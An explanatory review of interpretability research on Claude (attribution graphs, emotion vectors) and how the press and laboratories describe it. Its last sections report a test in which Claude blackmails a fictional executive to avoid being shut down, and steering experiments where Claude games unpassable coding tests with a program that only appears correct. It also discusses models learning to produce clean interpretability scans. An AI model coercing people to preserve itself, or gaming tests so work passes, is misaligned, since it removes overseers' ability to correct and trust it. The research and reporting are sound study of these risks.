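Most people see a much simpler version of the Dallas graph. DeepLearning.AI's article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarizes it in one sentence: the model determined internally that Dallas is in Texas, then predicted Austin from the ideas "say a capital" and "Texas".

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges before pruning. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between a graph's size and its completeness with a prompt in which the small model completes the acronym of a made-up organization, the International Advanced Security Group. The completeness score is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

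| Share of influence the program tries to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are too many for a newspaper graphic, so a person has to choose and group them. The link that Hanna and colleagues give for their Dallas graph contains 26 pinned nodes. Nineteen of them are in five named groups and seven stand alone:

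| Group | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Texas | 6 |
| Capital | 5 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 4 |
| State | 2 |
| Preposition followed by place name | 2 |

The "Texas" box therefore stands for six features, in layers from 4 to 20, that a person judged to be about Texas. The "capital cities" group includes feature 5,943 in layer 21, apparently the same feature that Lin used to compare two automatic labelling methods. The older method labelled it as a mix of locations, political words and code, and the newer one labelled it "cities". A newcomer who saw the older label might have left the feature out of the group.

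These choices involve a lot of judgement. In a graph for another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered on that prompt. In the basketball graph, their Michael Jordan group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They tried to group features automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

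The simplified diagrams also leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. The researchers deliberately did not measure how complete these diagrams are, and the completeness scores apply only to the pruned graphs. A journalist who prints a simplified diagram is printing the researchers' interpretation and should link to the full graph where possible.

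### How often a graph explains the answer

The researchers got satisfying insight from about 25% of the prompts they tried, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an outside summary of the paper. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them, so it isn't an accuracy rate, but it suggests that examples like Dallas are selected successes. Anyone shown an impressive graph, especially a policymaker deciding whether to rely on the method for audits, should ask how many prompts the presenters tried before finding it.

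The work is also slow. Ameisen and colleagues write that even a pruned graph takes considerable time and effort to understand, and people have to do most of the labelling and grouping by hand.

Part of every graph is unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model. On unusual text, errors can dominate. When the researchers asked Claude for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful, which is the kind of thing an auditor would want to know.

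Graphs on Neuronpedia may explain less than the ones in the paper. At launch, the site's Gemma graphs used per-layer transcoders, in which a feature contributes only to its own layer's MLP. On one example prompt, the researchers measured the share of influence they could trace back to the prompt without passing through an error. It was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the per-layer version. They used the 18-layer model, so the gap may be different for Gemma.

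Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs partly by merging steps. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph included a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If these features also strengthen each other in the real model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

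A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. The researchers found that in Claude, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, you have to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A user who makes only the Jordan graph would have no reason to look for the "can't answer" features.

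One graph also doesn't explain how a model behaves on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for individual prompts into an account of how a model does a whole task. The Dallas experiment is therefore evidence about that prompt, and finding out whether Gemma handles other cities the same way takes more graphs.

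Still, the graphs contain information about the models. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. In another test, they changed activations in the real model and in the corrected copy. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each additional layer. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains of steps.

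### The missing attention, and the tools that add it

Because the method copies the attention patterns from the real run, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Sometimes the reason is the whole answer. The researchers gave Claude this question:

*In what year did World War II end? (A) 1776 (B) 1945 (C) 1865*

Claude chose B. Its graph attributes this choice to a feature that activates on the tokens following "(b)", but doesn't explain how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer. With more experiments, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how the model used them. They had mostly chosen examples in which attention was not the key step. In many other cases, they wrote, the failure to explain attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

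OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, has since extended the method to attention. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could make the new graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The graphs still show transcoder features as circles, but add triangles for attention features, which carry information from one token to another. Clicking a triangle lists the features that contributed most to the connection, individually and in pairs. Each pair has one feature at the token receiving the information and one at the token supplying it.

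For the question about the war, such a list could show whether a feature for the correct option, on the tokens around "1945", made the model attend to those tokens when it chose a letter. The drawback is the number of pairs, since 100 active features at each of two tokens give 10,000 possible pairs for that connection alone. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated both the approach and this problem in 2025. The extra nodes and lists will also make the graphs harder for a beginner to read.

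Anthropic researchers Luger, Kamath and colleagues have also released HeadVis, a tool for studying attention directly. Neuronpedia features HeadVis, which lets visitors browse and investigate attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens in their own pattern.

### Can newcomers read the graphs?

Researchers outside Anthropic began using the method within months. In August 2025, Neuronpedia hosted *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a review of the method by 18 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. It reports replications and extensions of the original work. Four of the teams together built and compared eleven types of transcoder on several models. Their participation makes it less likely that the graphs depend on something peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's code. Several of the method's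 inventors helped write the review, so it was not an independent audit.

The collaboration also produced *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part YouTube series in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire explain what the graphs are and how to generate and analyse them. Despite the title, the series is better suited to technically curious people who plan to use the tool than to those who only want to know how chatbots work. An earlier episode of the *Latent Space* podcast included a demonstration of the viewer.

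Watching an expert analyse a graph is easier than analysing a new one. A useful test would be to give newcomers an unfamiliar graph and ask them to label the main features, group them and predict the effect of an intervention. Their scores would be a far better measure of whether they can analyse graphs than the number of graphs people have made.

The researchers' own mistakes suggest that newcomers would find it hard to label features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude completes "36+59=" and found that it works on the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel, then combines the results. At first, they labelled many of the features by reading the texts that activated them, as a Neuronpedia user would, and made what they call "numerous mistakes". For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending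 in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse because a number ending in 5 comes next in both cases.

They could correct the label because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No one can list every text about Texas, let alone every request that a model should refuse, and the researchers expected their labels to be worse in those areas.

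The results of interventions were also hard to predict. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in "36", Claude answered 98 instead of 95. It seemed to have kept the rough size of the sum but taken the last digit from 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in "59" should have made Claude take the last digit from 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

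## The microscope, biology and brain comparisons in laboratories' explanations

Attribution graphs are hard for newcomers to read, so Anthropic also explained its findings in plain language in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which came out on the same day as the two research papers. It has simplified diagrams and no equations, and calls the method an "AI microscope" and the results "AI biology". These comparisons make the work easier to follow, but each also suggests something about language models that the research doesn't show.

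### Rhymes, sums and languages

The article begins with questions anyone might have about a chatbot, such as whether it plans ahead. To find out, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word, then pick one that rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed the rabbit feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

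The research paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives stronger evidence than the article. Making the same change at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word. The researchers also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One line they print as a success ends in "hare", so the rabbit feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

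The second example is the sum 36 + 59 from the circuit-tracing paper. Claude estimates that the answer is near 92 and works out that the last digit is 5, then combines the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. According to Anthropic, Claude learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, but had to learn its own method of doing it.

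The lay article leaves out the best evidence that this method is general. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

The third example is about languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the same core features for smallness and opposites were active each time. Other features then determined the language of the answer. To see how general this was, they ran translated paragraphs through the model and measured the overlap:

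overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If 60 features were active on an English paragraph, 50 on its French translation and 30 on both, the overlap would be 30 out of 80 distinct features, or 0.375. The researchers compared the measured overlap for translations with that for unrelated paragraphs. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and Anthropic suggested that Claude might have a universal "language of thought".

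### Which caveats reached the press

Anthropic put three caveats near the top of its article, before the examples. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, some mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools, and understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The paper has other caveats that would have been just as useful to lay readers. The table also covers two news accounts, IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* and Waters's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025).

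| Caveat | Paper | Anthropic's article | IBM | Waters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method misses much of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an interview | Yes |
| Some findings may not be true of the real model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Short prompts take hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as "painstaking" |
| About a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planned words turned up in about half the poems | Yes | No | No | No |
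| English is the model's default language | Yes | No | No | No |

The omission about poems matters most, because Anthropic says without qualification in its summary that Claude will plan many words ahead. The researchers don't know whether Claude failed to plan the other half of the poems or whether their tools missed the plans. The omission about English makes the model look more neutral between languages than it is. In the paper, the shared features for largeness often push more strongly towards "large" or "big" than towards their equivalents in other languages.

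Two articles are too few to represent the press, but both contain errors that the microscope comparison makes more likely. IBM reported that researchers were watching Claude's processes "in real time", then mentioned near the end that even a short prompt can take hours to trace. Waters wrote that the model works out entire lines before writing the first word. The researchers found only candidates for the line's last word at the line break, and evidence that these influenced the words leading up to it. Waters also quotes Anthropic's blog post as saying that the company is "dissecting artificial neurons", but that sentence isn't in the current version of the post.

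Josh Batson, one of the researchers, was more careful when he spoke to a legal and policy audience on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*). He called the microscope a metaphor for a tool that extracts meaningful patterns of activation, and he qualified the claim about planning with "at least in this poetry context". A policymaker who listened to him would understand the result more accurately than one who read only Anthropic's summary.

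### The microscope

The comparison goes back to research on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying these networks neuron by neuron, as biologists study cells. They argued that microscopes had given scientists a new kind of thing to study as well as a sharper view of familiar ones. They also used this history to answer the criticism that their field was too qualitative. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, and the discovery of cells was a qualitative result.

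Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they might be wrong. Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and the third, that they form in much the same way as crystals, was badly mistaken. Following his example, Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks: that features are their basic units, that features connect to form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for their third claim.

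The comparison was closer in 2020 than it is now. Olah and colleagues studied a network's own neurons and the weights between them. They worked out from the weights how one family of neurons detects curves, then set new weights by hand and got curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. Anthropic's 2025 graphs instead describe a replacement model, a copy of Claude with a transcoder in place of its MLPs.

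The list of features researchers find in a model depends partly on their own choices, because a larger dictionary of features often splits one feature into several. A stronger microscope shows more detail but doesn't change how many cells there are. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* warns against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and the idea of a feature is still fuzzy.

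Real microscopy can be indirect too, so indirectness alone isn't a good objection to the microscope comparison. The Conversation's *Seeing what the naked eye can't* describes techniques that go beyond sight, and various structures inside cells that scientists still couldn't make out. But a lay reader who hears "microscope" will probably picture someone looking through a lens, and so has no reason to ask how closely the replacement model matches the original.

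The comparison is most helpful in explaining why researchers look inside a model without a specific theory to test. In the rhyme experiment, they expected improvisation and found planning, which suggests that the tools don't simply confirm what their users already believe. The researchers say many of their findings surprised them, but acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement because they didn't register their predictions in advance.

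### Grown or built?

Anthropic's researchers say that a fairly simple training algorithm produces very complicated mechanisms in language models, just as evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles. Batson told Lawfare that models are "almost like biological systems", and his colleague Emmanuel Ameisen told IBM that they are evolved more than built.

The main argument for studying models experimentally is that they learn methods nobody wrote. An engineer can explain an ordinary program's behaviour by reading its code, but the training code doesn't contain the method Claude uses to add 36 and 59. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to work more like a natural science, by making claims about a network that experiments could prove false. For example, researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

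*Book Review*, an essay on Uri Alon's textbook of systems biology, describes how Alon's examples of understandable structures in living things changed the reviewer's mind. The reviewer used to believe, as some others have, that organisms and neural networks were impossible to understand because nobody designed them. Claude's graph for the Dallas prompt contains one of the patterns Alon classified, which biologists call a coherent feedforward loop. The "Dallas" features support the answer "Austin" both directly and through the "Texas" features.

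The biology comparison is less helpful for explaining who is responsible for a model's behaviour. In a lay article about "AI biology", Claude's default of declining to answer unless it recognises a name can sound like a natural trait of a species. But Anthropic mentions in the same passage that it trains Claude not to make up answers, and a company with other priorities could have trained it differently. Developers choose what to train a model to do, even though they don't design every detail of its behaviour.

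The comparison also suggests that a finding about one specimen will hold for the rest of the species. The paper covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs at least once. In 2020, Olah and colleagues asked whether it would make sense to study cells in general if every species had completely different ones. If language models differ that much, researchers might have to start again with each new model.

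In one respect, the comparison with biology makes interpretability research sound harder than it is. Researchers can copy a model, run it on the same text a thousand times and change any number inside it, which no biologist can do with a living animal.

### An "MRI for AI"

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a long-term goal of giving advanced models a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor might with a patient. Amodei writes that he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. He also sets Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

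His best evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong with the model. A routine check-up has to work on a model that may be fine, and a clean result has to give people good reason to believe it.

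A clean result is worth little if the scan misses most problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the scan never raises a false alarm. If it catches 30% of flaws, the chance that a model has one after a clean scan is

0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

With a scan that catches 95% of flaws, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's researchers describe their own method as more like the less sensitive scan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* warns that the method would very likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

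Unlike a tumour in an MRI, a model can also adapt to its scan. If developers train a model until the scan looks clean, they may teach it to produce clean scans while leaving the flaw in place. Amodei raises this himself in a footnote. He recommends treating the scan like a hidden exam, which developers should use sparingly and be very hesitant to train on.

He said the scanner didn't exist yet. He called the practice "nascent and undeveloped" and argued against making it a legal requirement, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. Instead, he wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

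Some of this was lost when others repeated the comparison:

- ZME Science's *We Don’t Know How AI Works* correctly presented the MRI as something Anthropic hoped to develop.
- ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* had a headline saying that Amodei aimed to understand AI models by 2027. His actual goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, which is possible without understanding the whole model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain works.
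- EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), written by a lawyer, reported that Amodei and others had already created early, primitive versions of AI MRIs.

Of these comparisons, the one to MRI is the most likely to mislead a policymaker. Hospitals have used MRI scanners for decades, and radiologists know what a healthy brain looks like. An official who believes that an early version of such a scanner exists for AI might reasonably want to require its use.

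### Words for thinking

Explanations that compare models to brains also tend to use words for mental activity. The lay article describes Claude as thinking, planning, engaging in "motivated reasoning" and apparently being "unaware" of how it does arithmetic. Some of these words describe the experiments well, but others imply more than the experiments showed.

"Plan" is one of the better comparisons because it has a definite meaning here. The model represents a possible ending before it starts the line, and changing that representation changes the line. An accurate description without the word would be long and hard to read. Readers who think of "rabbit" as a plan will also correctly expect a different line if the researchers remove it. But they may also assume that Claude has wishes or ambitions, which a couplet can't show.

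"Language of thought" is a term from philosophy for the idea that thinking has parts that combine according to rules, much as words combine in a sentence. In the paper, researchers separately changed the operation (from opposites to synonyms), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer, and the model usually combined the new part correctly with the others. That's a long way from a complete language, but it supports the comparison more than shared features do, because two languages could activate the same features even if those features didn't combine according to rules.

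The claim about "bullshitting" is harder to defend. Anthropic borrows the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it to mean speaking without caring whether what one says is true. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one with their tools. Those tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, so the researchers may have missed it. Even if there was no calculation, its absence wouldn't show whether the model cared about the truth, or whether it can care about anything.

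The term "motivated reasoning" has a similar problem. When the researchers gave Claude a wrong hint about the answer, it worked backwards from the hint and invented a step that led to that answer. The graph shows that the hint influenced the step, which matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot's explanations. In people, though, motivated reasoning involves wanting a conclusion to be true, and nothing in the graph corresponds to such a desire.

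In Lifeboat Foundation's *Dario Amodei is Wrong*, a critic rejects the comparison with brain scans altogether, arguing that a mind isn't an object in space whose secret someone can expose slice by slice. This is a reasonable warning about the image "MRI" suggests, but it doesn't apply very well to the research, because Anthropic's researchers trace influences between features and then change them to see what happens. The critic also refers to "an artificial mind", and so accepts the part of the comparison that most needs evidence.

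### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a good comparison with neuroscience may not be reassuring, because neuroscience has trouble explaining the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested some of the field's standard methods on a chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and video games and has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied.

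For the paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would each still start.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
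| One game failed | 186 |

The transistors in the last row do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and Donkey Kong happened to need them when the other games didn't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that they were Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors also closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five that the researchers show had a direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but fell far short of explaining how the chip processes information.

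It's easy to make the same mistake with a feature's label. The rhyme experiment is better than the transistor experiment because the researchers also added features and got specific results. Switching on a "Donkey Kong transistor" during Space Invaders wouldn't produce Donkey Kong, but when the researchers added the "green" feature at the line break, they usually got a line ending in "green".

The larger problem is that nobody has a full account of Claude to compare with the graphs. Jonas and Kording knew that their results were misleading only because they already had the right answer, and they recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers could do this with small networks whose algorithms they know, and publish how often their tools recover the right one. Policymakers would learn much more from those results than from a comparison with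 a microscope.

Jonas and Kording were cautious about their own comparison too, because a chip isn't a brain and each of their three games used many of the chip's functions at once. They thought the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

### How such language affects readers

Psychologists have studied whether references to the brain make bad explanations more convincing. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or one that only restated the finding. Some explanations also contained irrelevant information about the brain. According to the summary in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), this information raised the ratings of bad explanations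 among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. All three groups still preferred the good explanations.

One item described people who know a fact and therefore overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than their own. The neuroscience version added that brain scans link this to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, but this detail doesn't explain the mistakes any better.

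The effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. Väth and colleagues gave this item to 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates over several years, with ratings from −2 to 2:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The added neuroscience barely helped the circular explanation and made the good one less satisfying. In an online experiment with 430 people, however, it raised ratings, mostly among those with less expertise. An analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants also found a mild effect on laypeople.

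Pictures of brains appear to have even less effect. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that brain images made articles about research seem better reasoned, but Michael and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2013. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, describe attempts to replicate the early findings on both text and images as largely unsuccessful. Their own experiments suggest a different danger, which is that people accept or criticise the same brain study depending on whether its result fits what they already believe. A policymaker who is already worried about AI, or dismissive of it, might treat an attribution graph the same way.

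These findings apply only partly to Anthropic's article. The neuroscience added in the experiments was deliberately irrelevant, while a model's features are often what needs explaining. Participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, but nobody tested whether they could use it. Still, two related results make it likely that some of the findings carry over. According to Väth and colleagues, people in a follow-up study gave higher ratings to explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, across several sciences. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people also like explanations that add an empty label, and feature labels can easily serve as empty labels.

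One explanation for why Claude sometimes invents facts about a person is that a familiar name can suppress its tendency to decline, even if it knows nothing else about them. A reader can use this to predict that Claude is more likely to invent facts about someone whose name it recognises than about a complete stranger. A less useful explanation is that Claude's "known answer" features become active, which sounds like a mechanism but barely helps a reader predict when the problem will occur. Researchers could repeat Weisberg's experiment with these two explanations, and ask people to predict when Claude is more likely to invent facts as well as to rate their satisfaction.

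There is also evidence that descriptions of AI change what people believe about it. In the 2025 experiment mentioned in the first section, people who saw language models presented as companions credited them with more mental capacities than people who saw them presented as machines or tools. The effect of Anthropic's wording could be smaller or different, because "Claude plans its rhymes" is a claim about a mechanism rather than a social role. To measure it, researchers could give some readers the original article and others a version that describes the same experiments in terms of features and activations, then ask both groups what would happen if the rabbit feature were suppressed and whether the experiment shows that Claude wants anything. Readers of the original might well do better on the first question and worse on the second.

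## "Panic" and other emotion words on television and in the news

On November 16, 2025, the CBS programme 60 Minutes aired "Inside Anthropic", a segment that used the word "panic". That is a stronger word than "planning", for example, which readers of Anthropic's article can check against the research paper. Viewers of the segment had much less to check "panic" against. *60 Minutes season 58*, a copy of Wikipedia's episode list on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the episode a figure of 11.025, presumably millions of viewers.

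### What CBS told its audience

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the written version of the segment, describes a test that Anthropic designed to leave Claude with few options. Claude played an email assistant at SummitBridge, a fictional company. From the emails, Claude learned that the company was about to shut it down and that Kyle, the only employee who could prevent this, was having an affair with a co-worker. Claude told Kyle to "cancel the system wipe" within five minutes or it would send the evidence to the board.

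Anderson Cooper interviewed Joshua Batson about why this happened. CBS wrote that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", and then wrote that Batson's team had noticed patterns of activity "they identified as panic" when Claude recognised that it was about to be shut down. Batson said that when Claude read about the affair, it saw an opportunity for blackmail.

These statements are compatible if "panic" is only a nickname for a pattern. But someone could just as easily conclude that the researchers had found real panic and that the first statement was a formality. CBS's written version doesn't explain how the team chose the label, whether the pattern also appears when Claude processes ordinary text, or whether changing it would have changed what Claude did. It reports that Claude decided on blackmail "right away", but not how often Claude did so.

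CBS reported that almost all the popular models Anthropic tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic's researchers later wrote that the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in this scenario because it was too aware of being evaluated. CBS didn't name the model in the retest, but if it was this one, Claude may have stopped partly because it recognised the test.

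### Finding a direction for an emotion

In April 2026, Anthropic published the kind of evidence the CBS account lacked, though it was mostly about desperation rather than panic. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The instructions banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey it through actions, dialogue and body language. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story. The direction for emotion e is

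v(e) = average for e − average over all emotions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the stories averaged (4, 1) for desperate, (0, 1) for calm and (2, 4) for happy. The overall average would be (2, 2). Subtracting it would give (2, −1) for the desperate direction and (−2, −1) for the calm direction. This subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short stories about people. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral dialogues.

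The results, which they call emotion vectors, are features found by averaging, the simpler method from AxBench, instead of with a sparse autoencoder.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active just before Claude's reply, although the user still sounded delighted.

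These vectors also respond to much smaller problems than a shutdown. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted during a programming session that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. The "panicked" vector, the closest in name to CBS's pattern, became active when Claude counted 21 customers in a document that listed 20.

The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story, depending on which emotion matters for the current or upcoming text. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose sharply while Claude was reading an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active again when Claude, as the assistant, planned the blackmail.

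Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a representation of a character's lasting emotional state. Their best candidate did well on their own test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to text with little emotional content. They couldn't rule out such a state, and even without one, a model can recover a character's mood from earlier tokens. But "Claude panicked" suggests a lasting state that belongs to Claude, and they found no good evidence of one.

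### Turning desperation up and down

The researchers next steered Claude with these vectors in two kinds of experiment. One was the blackmail scenario, run on an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The other was a set of seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass.

In one of these tasks, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than its programming language allowed. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total from the first number, the last number and the length of the list. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, it gives 4 × (2 + 8) / 2 = 20. In one run, Claude wrote a program that checked only the first ten numbers for even spacing and then used the formula. The program passed the tests, but it would give a wrong total for a list that became irregular after the tenth number.

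| Steering | Blackmail, in one version of the scenario | Cheating, on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |

A strength of 0.05 means that the added direction is 5% as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, this turns the activation by only about 3 degrees at each layer where the researchers add it. Louapre's Eiffel Tower setting of 8 turned Llama's activation by about 28 degrees.

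Across all seven programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as "calm" increased over the same range.

This is good evidence that the vectors affect what Claude does, because the rates moved in opposite directions for opposite changes. The evidence comes from contrived tests of one model, and Sofroniew and colleagues say emotion vectors are certainly not the only cause of either behaviour.

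The effect wasn't always visible in the text. With "calm" turned down, Claude wrote outbursts in capitals while it cheated, but with "desperate" turned up, it cheated on the list task with no clear sign of emotion. A reader of that transcript would have had no reason to suspect that desperation was involved.

The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for emotion-like behaviour driven by these representations. They write that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". They didn't investigate whether a language model could have such experience, and they leave the question open.

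### The paper and the press

Journalists need to distinguish between a model representing desperation and a model being desperate. They also need to avoid reporting that a model feels nothing when that question is still open.

The technology site The Decoder handled the first one well in *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The software publication InfoQ did less well in *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026). Argentina's El Destape, in *Furor por la revelación de Anthropic*, and the Brazilian business magazine Exame, in the column *IAs têm emoções?* (2026), contradicted themselves in opposite ways.

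The paper's own sentence is that the results are evidence that "models represent emotion concepts, and that these representations influence their behavior". Here is how the four accounts compare, with the Spanish and Portuguese translated:

| Outlet | Wording | Compared with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | "emotion-like representations" that can push the model toward blackmail | Keeps the distinction |
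| InfoQ | "specific brain activity patterns" | Claude has activations but no brain |
| El Destape | Headline: Claude has "emotions". Text: it can represent sadness but cannot feel it | The headline claims too much, and the text denies something the paper leaves open |
| Exame | Headline: "Not exactly". Text: the model "reacts emotionally" to its immediate context | The headline keeps the distinction and the text loses it |

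InfoQ's mistake is easy to make, since Anthropic's own article for general readers uses the phrase "neural activity patterns". El Destape put "emotions" in quotation marks in its headline, which signals some doubt but leaves unclear what is in doubt.

Overconfident denials that AI has feelings are just as common as overconfident claims that it does. CBS had already stated as fact that Claude has no feelings. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust writes that Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of genuine feelings in Claude. That is true, but it could mislead readers into thinking the researchers had looked for such evidence.

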